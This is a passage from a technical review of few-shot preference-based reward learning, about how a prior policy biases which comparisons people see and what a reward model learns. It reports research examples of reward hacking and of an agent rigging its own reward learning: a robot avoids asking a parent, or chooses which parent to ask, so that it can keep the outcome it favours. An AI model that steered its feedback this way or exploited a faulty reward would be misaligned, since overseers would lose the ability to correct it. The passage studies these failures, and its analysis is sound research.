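| Medium | 1,000,000 | 92 | 91 |
| Large | 100,000 | 0.5 | 36 |
| Large | 1,000,000 | 72 | 63 |

When the old policy came from limited data, copying its weights was much worse than starting from scratch, although the old policy's behaviour was still a useful guide. With ten times the data, copying the weights did as well as starting from scratch, or somewhat better. Results varied widely between runs, and the differences were mostly small or inconsistent in tasks with a simulated hand. The learners received the true reward, so the comparison does not measure effects on a learned reward.

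For few-shot preference learning, this suggests an option between copying the old policy and discarding it. The old policy can supply the first clips and lead the arm to the drawer, while a new network learns from the resulting experience under the new reward. This avoids inheriting an overfitted actor and an outdated critic, but the experience still reflects the old policy's biases. If that policy nearly always approached from the left, the new network will start with data that consists mostly of left-hand closings, even though its weights are random.

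## How the prior policy limits what the comparisons can teach

When adaptation starts from a prior policy that closes a drawer from the left, almost every attempt the person compares closes it from the left. The reward model still scores attempts that close it from the right, but those scores aren't based on the person's comparisons.

### Rewards that fit the same labels

Because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences in return, labels cannot distinguish two reward models that agree on the clips. Let $\Sigma$ be the set of segments the person has seen, and suppose two reward models have returns $R$ and $R'$ with

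$$R'(\sigma)=R(\sigma)+c\quad\text{for every }\sigma\in\Sigma,$$

where $c$ is a constant. The constant cancels in every pair shown, so both models have the same cross-entropy loss. On states and actions that appear in no clip, they can differ by any amount. Collecting more labels on the same kinds of clip doesn't help, because the equality holds for any number of pairs.

Suppose the clips show only hovering and closings from the left. Reward A counts closings from either side equally, reward B counts only closings from the left, and reward C, the new user's actual preference, adds a bonus for closings from the right.

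| | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return of a hovering clip | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Return of a left-hand closing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Return of a right-hand closing | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| Predicted chance that the user prefers right to left | 50% | 0.005% | 99.3% |

The three rewards make identical predictions for every pair of clips the user sees. Under A, changing sides does not increase the new policy's reward, so the policy will probably keep the side it started with. Under B, even a policy with random weights will learn to close from the left.

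Networks do learn rules like reward B. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, fitted a reward network to an expert's runs in a small grid world with one goal square. The expert covered the goal on arriving, so in every run the goal disappeared from view just as the expert succeeded. The network apparently learned to reward the disappearance. When the researchers removed the goal, the network gave a reward close to 1, and when they added a second goal, the reward for reaching one of them was about 0. This happened even though the training data contained exact reward values, which are more informative than comparisons.

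Policies trained on this faulty reward still did about as well as policies trained on the true one, even with two goals on the grid. A reward error outside the comparison data matters only if it changes which behaviour scores best.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that comparisons can determine the reward of every possible transition. The proof assumes that a person follows the Bradley–Terry model and answers unlimited questions about all possible segments, down to a single step compared with an empty clip. If the person compares only whole episodes, the answers do not determine the rewards of unreachable transitions, and they also do not rule out some adjustments to the reward that do not affect which policy is best. A prior policy that never goes right in effect makes the right-hand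 transitions unreachable while the person is answering, but the new policy can still reach them later.

### Behaviour that is rare in the clips

A prior policy may occasionally close from the right. If it does so in 1 segment in 1,000, as rarely as the random arm shut the drawer in the earlier example, there is again an 82% chance that 100 comparisons never show it. The user would need about 1,500 comparisons for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. One example is weak evidence because its label may be a mistake. Collecting 20 pairs in which exactly one clip shows a right-hand closing would take about 10,000 comparisons, or 11 hours at four seconds each.

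Choosing pairs on which several reward models disagree may reduce that number. About 20 of 20,000 stored segments would show right-hand closings, and the models might well disagree about them. But they might also agree for a bad reason, such as having started from the same pre-trained weights. No selection rule can find a behaviour that is missing from the stored segments.

Questions asked during training correct overrated behaviour much better than underrated behaviour. When overrated behaviour turns up in new clips, the person can mark it down, as on Atari. Christiano and colleagues found that without this correction, when all the labels came from early clips, the learned reward captured only part of the true one and could lead to bizarre behaviour. If the reward model underrates a behaviour, the policy avoids it, so the person doesn't see it and can't correct the rating. An underrated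 right-hand closing can therefore stay underrated through many rounds of questions, unless the procedure deliberately widens the range of behaviour each round.

### McKinney and the relearning test

A policy that trains alongside its reward model can hide gaps in the reward, because the policy no longer needs guidance in situations it has already learned to avoid. The relearning test checks for such gaps by training a new, randomly initialised policy on the frozen reward, as Ibarz and colleagues did on Atari. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) studies this test.

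Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. A program compared 2,000 pairs of 50-step segments, 40 pairs in each of 50 rounds. They varied only how long the data-collecting policy trained between rounds. Its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps, or from 20,000 to 160,000 steps per round. For each setting they made 10 runs, then trained 5 new policies on the reward from each run.

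Longer training raised the true return of the data-collecting policy but lowered the true return of the new policies. McKinney and colleagues found that with 8 million training steps, nearly all the clips showed good running, while with 1 million they covered the range from bad to good more evenly. They hypothesize that the reward model overfitted to good running and had too few examples of the transition from bad to good, where a new policy needs guidance.

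The effect did not appear in a small grid world, where training the data-collecting policy for longer did not make the new policies perform worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the task is so simple that the data-collecting policy either finds the best behaviour or fails completely, so a gradual decline is unlikely.

In another grid world, with two rooms joined by a narrow gap, the data-collecting policy mostly stayed in the room that gave reward. The reward network had little data about the other room, so it sometimes gave squares there a very high score. Some new policies trained on a single network's reward did much better than the data-collecting policy, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the corresponding data-collecting policy. Separate networks tend to make different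 errors where they have no data, so averaging lowers the highest false scores. Averaging made almost no difference to the data-collecting policy itself, so the benefit appeared only in the relearning test.

The data-collecting policy started from random weights in all of these experiments, so they are only indirect evidence about prior policies. If the overfitting explanation is right, a competent prior should make the problem worse, because even the first clips would show good behaviour. Anchoring might also take a form that some relearning tests would miss. A reward that favours the left could still train a new policy to close drawers well, so a test that measured only whether the drawer shut would not detect the bias.

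New policies can also perform well when trained on a learned reward. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) started from a hand-written reward and used comparisons to learn a correction to it. New policies trained on the corrected reward were nearly optimal in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin treatment. The hand-written part may have helped, since it gives sensible scores to at least some behaviour that no clip shows. In the insulin task, though, performance got worse when the new policies trained for much longer than the policies used during reward learning.

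### Why a low training error is not enough

A reward model that predicts the person's labels well may still be wrong about rare behaviour. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, work out when this can lead to a bad policy. Let $D$ be the distribution of state-action pairs in the training data, $R$ the true reward per step and $\hat R$ the learned one. The expected error is at most $\varepsilon$ if

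$$\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\frac{|\hat R(s,a)-R(s,a)|}{\operatorname{range}R}\right]\le\varepsilon,$$

where the range is the difference between the highest and lowest true reward. Training then produces a policy that is optimal for $\hat R$. Its regret is its shortfall in true return, on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. Fluri and colleagues call $D$ safe, for a given $\varepsilon$ and a regret limit $L$, if every reward model with an expected error of at most $\varepsilon$ leads to regret below $L$.

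Their positive result requires $D$ to give every state-action pair a positive probability. Some sufficiently small $\varepsilon$ then makes $D$ safe, and it is enough that

$$\varepsilon<\frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{range}J_R}{\operatorname{range}R}\cdot\min_{s,a}D(s,a)\cdot L.$$

Here $J_R$ is a policy's expected true return, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, determines how much less later rewards count. Since $(1-\gamma)\operatorname{range}J_R$ cannot exceed $\operatorname{range}R$, the bound is at most about $0.7\,L$ times the probability of the rarest pair. If that probability is one in a million and $L$ is 0.1, the error must be below about $7\times10^{-8}$. If the prior policy supplies all the data and never takes some action, the smallest probability is zero and the guarantee no longer applies.

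The negative result is that $D$ is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least $L$ and the state-action pairs it visits have a total probability below $\varepsilon$ under $D$. For example, suppose a policy swings wildly at the drawer, its state-action pairs make up 0.05% of the data, and the permitted error is 0.1%. A reward model can be exact everywhere else and score the swings slightly above the highest true reward. Its expected error is only about 0.05%, but the best policy under that model is the one that swings.

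The same calculation also applies in the opposite direction, which is the one that matters for anchoring. If the state-action pairs specific to right-hand closings make up 0.05% of the data, a reward model can give them the lowest possible score and still meet the error limit. The best policy for that reward will close from the left.

No dataset is safe if enough high-regret policies visit entirely different state-action pairs. For example, if the permitted error is 1% and there are 100 such policies, at least one of them must make up 1% of the data or less, however carefully someone chose the clips. Fluri and colleagues also show that their negative results extend to rewards learned from comparisons. For one-step tasks, they prove that data from a reference policy is unsafe, even when a KL penalty keeps the new policy near it, if every state has a bad action that the reference policy chooses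 rarely enough.

These are worst-case results, in which a single bad reward model is enough to make a distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that model. In a summary of the work, Lukas Fluri writes that deep learning often does better than the worst case and that it remains unclear how many failures in practice have this cause. For a prior policy, the narrower conclusion is that a low error on held-out clips from that policy is not evidence that the reward model is accurate on behaviour missing from those clips.

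### Judging a clip against the policy's usual behaviour

The prior policy can also influence how people judge the clips they do see. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, the workers rated the dog on a slider from −50 to 50. For the first two episodes, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. In the third, every dog took the same acceptable but roundabout route.

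Workers who had seen bad behaviour gave the first step of that route an average rating of 9.8, while those who had seen acceptable behaviour gave it −18.3 and those who had seen good behaviour gave it −10.8. Only the first group differed significantly from the others. The workers praised the step when it improved on the behaviour they had seen and punished it otherwise.

MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the advantage function,

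$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s).$$

Here $V^\pi(s)$ is the future reward expected from state $s$ under the current policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the future reward expected if the agent takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. A mediocre action's advantage is positive if the policy usually does worse and negative if it usually does better. The model fits the experiment only roughly. It predicts a rating near zero when the dog repeats its acceptable route, but workers who saw this gave the lowest ratings of all.

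Comparisons remove part of this effect, because an expectation that lowers both clips' ratings by the same amount cancels out. But suppose one clip shows a drawer being closed from the left as usual, and the other shows a clumsy attempt from the right that leaves it half open. A user who wants to encourage the change may choose the attempt, and the reward model will then learn that a half-open drawer can be worth more than a shut one. Once the policy has switched sides, the same user would reject that attempt, and the reward model would have to fit both answers because it trains on all the labels so far.

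It is uncertain how often this happens with comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people's preferences between short clips follow regret, measured against the best possible behaviour, more closely than total reward. If so, people would judge clips against a standard that stays fixed as the policy changes, and the prior policy would influence the labels less.

### When the policy can steer the learning

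Since the policy determines which questions the person answers, the learned reward depends partly on the policy. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) formalise this problem in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They call a learning process unriggable if the average reward function it ends up with is the same whatever policy the agent follows. A process is uninfluenceable, which is a stricter condition, if the right reward is a fact about the environment and the agent's observations only help to infer it.

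By this definition, ordinary reward fitting can be riggable. Suppose closing the drawer from the right is worth 5 extra units of return to half of all users and nothing extra to the rest, so the average bonus is 2.5. Assume the reward model learns a user's bonus from one clear comparison and otherwise sets it to zero. If the prior policy collects 100 comparisons, the user has an 18% chance of seeing at least one right-hand closing, so the average learned bonus is $0.18\times2.5=0.45$. A policy that often used both sides would raise that average to about 2.5.

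The distortion in the first case comes from treating missing data as evidence that the right side has no value. A learner that tracked its uncertainty would avoid this. It would estimate the bonus at 2.5 before any questions and keep that estimate if no right-hand closing appeared, though without those clips it would still have no information about what this particular user wants.

In a grid world from Armstrong and colleagues, a robot plans with such a process in mind. It can collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. It is supposed to ask a parent which career is right. If it doesn't ask, it gives each career half weight. When both parents would answer "doctor", the robot learns not to ask. It takes the money and values the outcome at 4.9, although the true reward is −0.1. In another version, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The robot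 goes to the mother for an answer it can already predict, because only her actual answer makes the money count in full.

The standard preference-learning loop trains the policy to maximise the current reward model's score, without planning for how later labels will change that model. A left-handed drawer policy therefore doesn't avoid the right in order to escape correction, but the effect on the data is the same as if it did.

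Armstrong and colleagues propose, as one remedy, learning the reward that would have resulted if a fixed default policy had gathered the information. In preference learning, this could mean taking all the clips from one fixed policy, so that the policy in training cannot influence the labels. If the fixed policy is the prior policy, however, the comparisons will never cover behaviour that the prior policy leaves out. The person also loses the chance to correct behaviour that the reward model scores too highly. Armstrong and colleagues note that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so keeping the ability to intervene means accepting some influence.

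### Widening the questions, and what it costs

The most direct remedy is to show the person clips that the prior policy would not produce. If another policy can close the drawer from the right, the person can answer 20 comparisons between its clips and the prior policy's in about 80 seconds. Getting the same 20 comparisons from the prior policy alone would take the 11 hours calculated above. The main difficulties are obtaining the other policy and knowing that the side of approach is worth asking about.

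A random policy is always available as a reference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested one in their reward-repair experiments, where each question pairs a clip from the current policy with one from a reference policy. The randomly initialised reference worked about as well as the usual one. They think this is because its coverage of states and actions mattered more than its performance. On the drawer task, an arm moving at random would reach many hand positions but rarely close the drawer, so comparisons using its clips would probably not reveal a preference about how to close it.

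Stored data can fill some gaps without new practice. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin (2023) selects questions from existing recordings of related tasks in the same environment, then trains the policy on those recordings too. This avoids the expense and danger of trying unfamiliar behaviour on a real robot, but it requires recordings with enough variety. McKinney and colleagues describe a method by Reddy and colleagues in which users judge hypothetical behaviour generated by a learned model of the environment. The model has to be good enough, and in the original version users gave numerical rewards instead of comparisons.

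Every question about unusual behaviour also uses a label that could have improved the current policy. Hu, Li and colleagues argue that this loss is large in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They found that common selection rules often chose clips of behaviour the current policy had already abandoned. Their method takes clips only from recent episodes, usually the last ten, and it learned more than PEBBLE from the same number of labels. On locomotion tasks, performance fell when they took 20% or 50% of the questions from the agent's entire stored experience instead.

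These comparisons are good evidence against labelling old clips at random, but weaker evidence against adding clips that fill a known gap. The old clips came from the same agent's earlier behaviour, and the experiments measured how well that agent performed but did not include a relearning test. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their learned reward may differ from the true one while giving the current policy better guidance. That may be a good trade-off if the user needs only the final policy and the prior policy already behaves roughly as they want, but it is a bad one if they want something the prior policy rarely does or plan to reuse the reward.

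Changes to the reward model can compensate for some missing clips. Averaging several networks makes very high scores for unseen behaviour less likely, but it takes extra computation and may also make the policy less likely to try the right-hand side by chance and so produce the missing clips. A simpler reward generalises more predictably to new behaviour. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which makes it easier to choose informative questions. With such a reward, the model can learn from comparisons of left-hand closings how much the user dislikes hard impacts, which also applies on the right. But it can't learn the weight on the side of approach, because that feature has the same value in every closing the user sees.

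## Adding the prior policy's behaviour to the preference data

Another way to fill gaps in the comparisons is to record a competent policy and add segments of its behaviour to the data. The effect depends on whether a person compares those segments with others, and may reject them, or a rule favours them automatically.

### The Michigan experiment

In a June 2024 course project at the University of Michigan, Kapnadak and colleagues added a prior policy to the 2022 few-shot method. Only the data-generating part of the published code still worked for them, so they wrote the rest. They pre-trained a reward model on ten Meta-World tasks, including Drawer Close, and adapted it to four new ones: Drawer Open, Lever Pull, Shelf Place and Sweep Into.

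They compared three meta-learning algorithms. One was MAML, as in the 2022 method. Another was Reptile, which trains on each earlier task for several steps and then moves the shared weights $\psi$ towards the results:

$$\psi\leftarrow\psi+\alpha\sum_i\big(\tilde\psi_i-\psi\big)$$

Here $\tilde\psi_i$ stands for the weights after training on task $i$. The third was their own variant, iterated MAML, which takes several trial steps on each task instead of one and then updates the shared weights to reduce the loss at $\tilde\psi_i$.

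Adaptation to a new task took 75 epochs (passes through the data), compared with 1,000 for pre-training. Kapnadak and colleagues present this as support for the few-shot approach, but they do not report how many comparisons each adaptation used, and epochs measure only training time.

For each new task they prepared two datasets. One contained noisy behaviour of the kind the 2022 method uses. The other also contained their "prior", which was noise-free segments from a separate expert policy for the same task. They added this expert data to the adaptation data and to the validation data used to measure how often the reward model correctly predicted the preferred segment. A poster on the project, *Few-Shot Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* by Kapnadak, Anand and colleagues, describes comparisons between the expert's clean segments and the original noisy ones.

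The results cover Drawer Open and Lever Pull, two of the four new tasks. The prior did not generally improve accuracy, which fell significantly for Reptile on Drawer Open and for iterated MAML on Lever Pull. The poster, which seems to be earlier, shows a slight gain for Reptile. Accuracy rose after the team multiplied the rewards in the prior's data by 1.5.

This is weak evidence about prior policies. It is student work that measured only accuracy on comparisons and trained no policy, so it can't show whether a robot arm would have opened the drawer. Kapnadak and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and planned to train policies next. Hejna and Sadigh, by contrast, reported success rates on the tasks themselves.

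Even the accuracies are hard to compare. The runs with and without the prior used different validation sets, so a fall in accuracy could mean a worse reward model or a harder test. The data without the prior also probably contained expert behaviour, since 15 of every 50 episodes for the pre-training tasks came from the task's expert with some noise. If the data for the new tasks was collected the same way, the prior only added more and cleaner expert data, which might explain why it helped so little.

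### How rescaling flips labels

A program labelled every comparison by adding up each segment's rewards and choosing the segment with the higher total. Multiplying the prior's rewards by 1.5 therefore affects the data only by changing which segment wins some comparisons. It doesn't give the prior's comparisons more weight.

Suppose a segment from the prior policy earns 8 per step and the alternative earns 10. Over 25 steps the totals are 200 and 250, so the alternative is preferred. After rescaling, the prior's segment earns 12 per step, for a total of 300, and is preferred instead. The label has flipped although the behaviour in both segments is unchanged.

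More generally, let $p$ be the total reward of the prior's segment and $q$ that of the alternative. With positive rewards, the label flips whenever

$$p<q<1.5\,p.$$

Every flip favours the prior. According to *Meta-World+*, the benchmark's current rewards range from 0 to 10 per step. On that scale, any prior segment that averages more than 6.7 will beat even an alternative that earns 10 at every step.

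If the new user values a right-hand closing at 10 and the prior's left-hand closing at 8, the rescaled labels mark the left-hand closing as better. A reward model fitted to these labels will score the left-hand closing higher, and a policy trained on that reward from random weights will also favour it.

The direction of the bias depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Subtracting 10 from every step's reward changes no preference between segments of equal length. But a prior segment that earned 8 now earns −2, and the same multiplication lowers it to −3, so it would lose to an alternative at −2.5 that it should beat.

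Kapnadak and colleagues caution that rescaling puts the two datasets on different reward scales, with unknown effects on a trained policy, and they suggest sampling the prior's segments more often instead. That would leave every label correct but shift the training data further towards the prior's behaviour.

### What the higher accuracy could mean

If the labels came from total rewards, as the poster describes, rescaling could change the measured accuracy only by flipping labels, apart from random variation between runs. The flipped labels may have been in the adaptation data, the validation data or both. Kapnadak and colleagues do not say whether they also rescaled the validation rewards, but they may well have, since they had added the prior's data to both sets.

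In that case the higher accuracy could be an artefact. Suppose every prior segment averages 8 per step and the alternatives are spread evenly between 0 and 10. A reward model that always ranks the prior's segment higher is right 80% of the time on the original labels. After rescaling, the prior's segments average 12 and score higher than every alternative, so the same reward model is right 100% of the time without having learned anything more about the task.

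If the validation labels were not rescaled, training on partly false labels would have improved predictions of the true ones. That could happen if the expert's segments were nearly always better and rescaling helped the network learn this within 75 epochs. Scoring the models on the original labels would distinguish the two explanations. Scoring them separately on pairs without a segment from the prior policy would also help, since rescaling leaves those labels unchanged.

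### Errors that all favour one policy

Mistaken labels are common in preference learning, and methods that try to filter them out usually assume the mistakes are random. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) study feature-dependent noise, where mistakes depend on what the clips show. They write $N(\tau_1,\tau_2)$ for the probability that a labeller reverses the correct answer for a pair of clips. $N$ is the same for every pair if mistakes are random, but it varies with feature-dependent noise. For example, it may be higher when two clips look alike.

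Rescaling the prior's rewards is an extreme case of feature-dependent noise. For comparisons between the prior and an alternative, $N$ is 1 when the alternative is better by a factor of less than 1.5, and 0 otherwise.

Li and colleagues reversed 10% to 40% of the labels in simulated walking and running tasks and in three Meta-World tasks. They tested RIME, a leading method for filtering out random mistakes. Some kinds of feature-dependent mistakes significantly reduced its performance, and in most settings a method with no filter could do better. In a walking task, however, mistakes linked to large differences in joint torque did less harm than random ones. None of the tests used mistakes that consistently favour one policy.

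A filter could even strengthen a bias towards the prior. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three reward models together, each on the 60% of comparisons that another model fits with the smallest loss. This makes sense when mistakes are random, because a wrong label usually conflicts with the pattern in the others. But if most of the labels involving the prior favour it, the models will learn that pattern. The correct labels against the prior will then have the largest losses, and the filter will tend to discard them.

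### Comparing the current policy with a reference

Preference-Based Reward Repair, by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, instead uses the prior policy to supply one episode in each comparison, and that episode may not be the preferred one. The method learns a correction $g$ that is added to a hand-written reward $\hat r_0$. In each round, the algorithm trains a policy on the corrected reward, records $k$ episodes from that policy and $k$ from the prior policy, which serves as a fixed reference, and collects a preference for each of the $k^2$ pairs. It then fits a new correction to all the comparisons so far.

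The correction minimises a loss with three terms:

$$\mathcal L(g)=\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}(\hat r_0+g)+\frac{\lambda_1}{|\mathcal D^+|}\sum_{\mathcal D^+}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big]+\frac{\lambda_2}{|\mathcal D^-|}\sum_{\mathcal D^-}g(\tau_{\text{win}})^2$$

Here $g(\tau)$ is the total correction over an episode $\tau$. The set $\mathcal D^+$ contains the pairs that the hand-written reward already ranks correctly, $\mathcal D^-$ contains the rest, and $\tau_{\text{win}}$ is the episode that the labeller preferred.

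The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss. The second discourages changing the scores of episodes in pairs that the hand-written reward ranked correctly. The third applies to pairs it ranked wrongly and discourages raising the preferred episode's score, so the easiest way to fit the label is to lower the other episode's score.

This choice matters for behaviour that nobody has compared yet. Suppose the hand-written reward gives 12 to an exploit (behaviour that scores well but that the person doesn't want), 10 to an untried alternative, and 8 to the reference policy's behaviour. The person prefers the reference policy's behaviour to the exploit.

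| Behaviour | Hand-written reward | After raising the winner by 6 | After lowering the loser by 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Untried alternative | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Reference policy | 8 | 14 | 8 |

Both corrections put the reference 2 points ahead of the exploit, so both give the person's answer a probability of 88% and have the same cross-entropy loss. But the next policy will copy the reference after the first correction and try the alternative after the second. The third term favours the second correction because, before weighting, it adds $6^2=36$ to the loss for the first and nothing for the second.

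Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a similar example to show how their method can find the best behaviour after a single comparison, and they also show how it can stop too early. Suppose the best behaviour has a hand-written score of only 7. The person prefers the alternative, which scores 10, to the reference, which scores 8. This agrees with the hand-written reward, so the second term discourages any further change. The policy will stay with the alternative and never try the best behaviour.

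### Four tasks with faulty rewards

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks in which training on the hand-written reward leads to bad behaviour.

| Task | Result of training on the hand-written reward | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic lockdowns | Keeps strict rules when infections are low, because the reward omits their political cost | Imitates real governments' strategies | 6,241 |
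| Insulin dosing | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
| Merging traffic | Blocks the on-ramp to keep the average speed on the highway high | Imitates a few runs of a model of human drivers | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Stays at a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered | Waters only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

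A program generated the labels from the true reward, with random mistakes that followed the Bradley–Terry model. The 6,241 comparisons are far more than few-shot learning would use. At four seconds each, they would take a person about seven hours to label, and most involved whole episodes instead of short clips.

After two rounds, the method had a higher true return than all the alternatives in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, traffic, it matched a method that learned the reward from comparisons alone. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative in all four tasks. These alternatives included residual reward models, which also learn a correction but use the standard loss. The method also outperformed its reference policy in every task.

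The main results averaged three runs per method. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later added six more, and the method's lead over every alternative was statistically significant in at least one round of every task except traffic.

This success depended on the hand-written reward. When a randomly initialised network replaced it in the tomato task, the method did not reach near-optimal performance. Performance in that task held up when the randomness in the labels increased by 10%, but fell when the randomness doubled, which would reduce a labeller's accuracy on a typical clear pair from 90% to 75%.

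### Correct labels can still produce anchoring

The experiment most relevant to prior policies removed the two extra terms and kept the same kind of comparisons. True returns were lower and less stable in all four tasks, and the corrected reward began giving higher scores to the reference policy's suboptimal actions.

In the tomato task, for example, the reference policy waters only three tomatoes. Early in training, the other policy usually does worse, so the labeller prefers the reference's episodes. With the standard loss alone, the correction raises the scores along the reference's route without a firm limit. The next policy then follows that route and doesn't explore the rest of the grid, where other tomatoes need water.

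Anchoring can occur even when these labels are all correct and the person is free to reject the prior's behaviour. Watering three tomatoes is better than standing at the sprinkler, but the labels don't show that those three are better to water than the others. If the person keeps choosing the prior's behaviour over poor alternatives, the reward model can learn to assign high reward to everything the prior does, including its faults.

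Removing just one term had a smaller effect. It reduced performance only in the pandemic task, where the second term mattered more, and in the insulin task, where the third mattered more. So the evidence for the two terms together is stronger than the evidence for either alone.

Comparing episodes with the reference also mattered. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained residual reward models with the three-term loss but kept the usual way of choosing comparisons, the models were less data-efficient than the full method in every task except traffic. When half of the comparisons were between two episodes from the current policy, early results were worse in the tomato and pandemic tasks, and performance fell in later rounds of the insulin task. But in the pandemic task, this mixture eventually did better than comparing only with the reference.

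The reference doesn't have to be good at the task, because the method uses its behaviour as a contrast to expose errors in the current reward rather than as the right answer. This explains how the randomly initialised reference mentioned earlier could succeed.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove a minimum level of performance under strong assumptions. The labeller must compare every pair of episodes from the two policies without mistakes, judging each episode by how far its actions fall short of the best ones. The corrected reward must also fit every answer. If another round then leaves the policy unchanged, its true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. This holds because the labeller has already compared this policy with the reference, and a reward that fits those answers could not make the policy optimal if the reference were better. The proof does not guarantee that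 the policy is optimal under the true reward.

A variant of the algorithm adds exploration for cases where comparisons with the reference would reveal too little. It keeps a set of policies that could still be optimal, given the answers so far. If comparing two policies from that set would be much more informative, it compares those two instead of using the reference. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, the variant's total shortfall after $T$ rounds grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The experiments on the four tasks left out this exploration step because it is impractical with neural networks.

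### Starting weights and retraining

In the pandemic, insulin and traffic tasks, every new policy also started from the reference policy's weights. In the tomato task, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used random weights because a policy that started from the reference's weights didn't exploit the hand-written reward. The reward was just as faulty whichever weights the policy started from, but a test that used only the reference's weights would have missed the fault.

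This complicates the earlier retraining results, in which new policies did well on the repaired reward. Longer training harmed the insulin policy, but it improved the result in the pandemic task and did no harm in traffic. Because of the insulin result, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training a new policy for about as many steps as each policy received while the reward was being repaired.

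They describe the new policies as newly initialised with different random seeds, but also state that policies in these three tasks always start from the reference's weights. It is therefore unclear whether the retrained policies started from random weights. If those policies did not, the test shows that the results are repeatable, but it is weaker evidence that the reward can guide a policy that has no prior.

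### The prior as the right answer

Automatic labels can outweigh a person's answers when the person gives only a few. Suppose 100 automatic labels mark the prior's left-hand closings as better than right-hand ones. The user then answers 20 similar comparisons and chooses the right-hand closing every time. If the reward model treats all 120 pairs alike, the cross-entropy loss is smallest when it predicts that the left-hand closing is preferred with probability $100/120$, or 83%. To reverse the ranking, the user would have to give more than 100 answers or, with only 20 answers, each automatic label would have to count for less than a fifth of a human one.

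Automatic labels are more reasonable when the prior's behaviour comes from the person whose preferences matter. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* used such labels with mixed results, since they assume that the demonstrator always plays better than the agent. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) describes a more elaborate method, which trains a policy to imitate human demonstrations and runs it in a learned simulation with varying amounts of random action. The method then labels runs with less randomness as better than runs with more, and any demonstration as better than any run of the imitating policy.

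These labels require no further human work, and most will be correct if the demonstrator is skilled, because random actions rarely improve on skilled ones. However, they rank runs by how closely they follow the demonstrator. If a random action leads the arm to close the drawer from the right, the rule marks that run as worse than a less random run that closes it from the left, even if the user would have preferred the right.

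A demonstration can instead provide a starting estimate that comparisons refine. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), starting with one demonstration made learning significantly faster in simulations of driving, landing a spacecraft and controlling a robot arm. In a user study, participants taught an arm to reach a goal while keeping low and avoiding an obstacle. One system used a single demonstration and 15 comparisons, and the other used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward from demonstrations. In several cases, inverse reinforcement learning gave too much weight to avoiding the obstacle.

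Huang and colleagues keep demonstrations out of the preference data altogether. They use one to three of them to pre-train the policy, then add an imitation loss to its training objective:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{policy}}=\mathcal L_{\text{SAC}}+4\,\mathcal L_{\text{imitation}}$$

The first term is the soft actor-critic loss, which uses the learned reward. With 40% of labels wrong, this approach reached about 80% success on Meta-World tasks. The imitation loss can still keep the policy close to the demonstrator's behaviour, and it can affect the reward through the clips the policy produces. But if the user disagrees with the demonstrator, the developer can remove the imitation loss without finding and deleting false labels, though some bias may remain in clips the policy has already produced.

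Recording which policy produced each segment in a mixed dataset is useful for later checks, and *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) shows why it can also matter for learning. Some methods assume that people judge a segment by how close its actions come to the best possible behaviour, and treat every segment as if an optimal policy had produced it. When segments come from policies of different quality, such a method may attribute a poor outcome to chance when a poor policy caused it.

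Cho and colleagues therefore score an action by

$$Q^\pi(s,a)-V^{\pi^*}(s),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that produced the segment and $\pi^*$ is the optimal one. The first quantity is the return expected after the action if $\pi$ continues, and the second is the return expected under the best policy. Suppose an arm moves to the right of the drawer. That action gets a low score if a left-handed prior policy took it and would now miss the handle, but a high score if a policy that can close from the right took it.

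Training an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model doesn't require a record of which policy produced each clip, because the model adds up the rewards of the clip's steps in the same way for any policy. But the record lets a developer give less weight to comparisons that include the prior policy's clips, remove them, or measure accuracy without them.

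## Adapting the reward model without losing the original task

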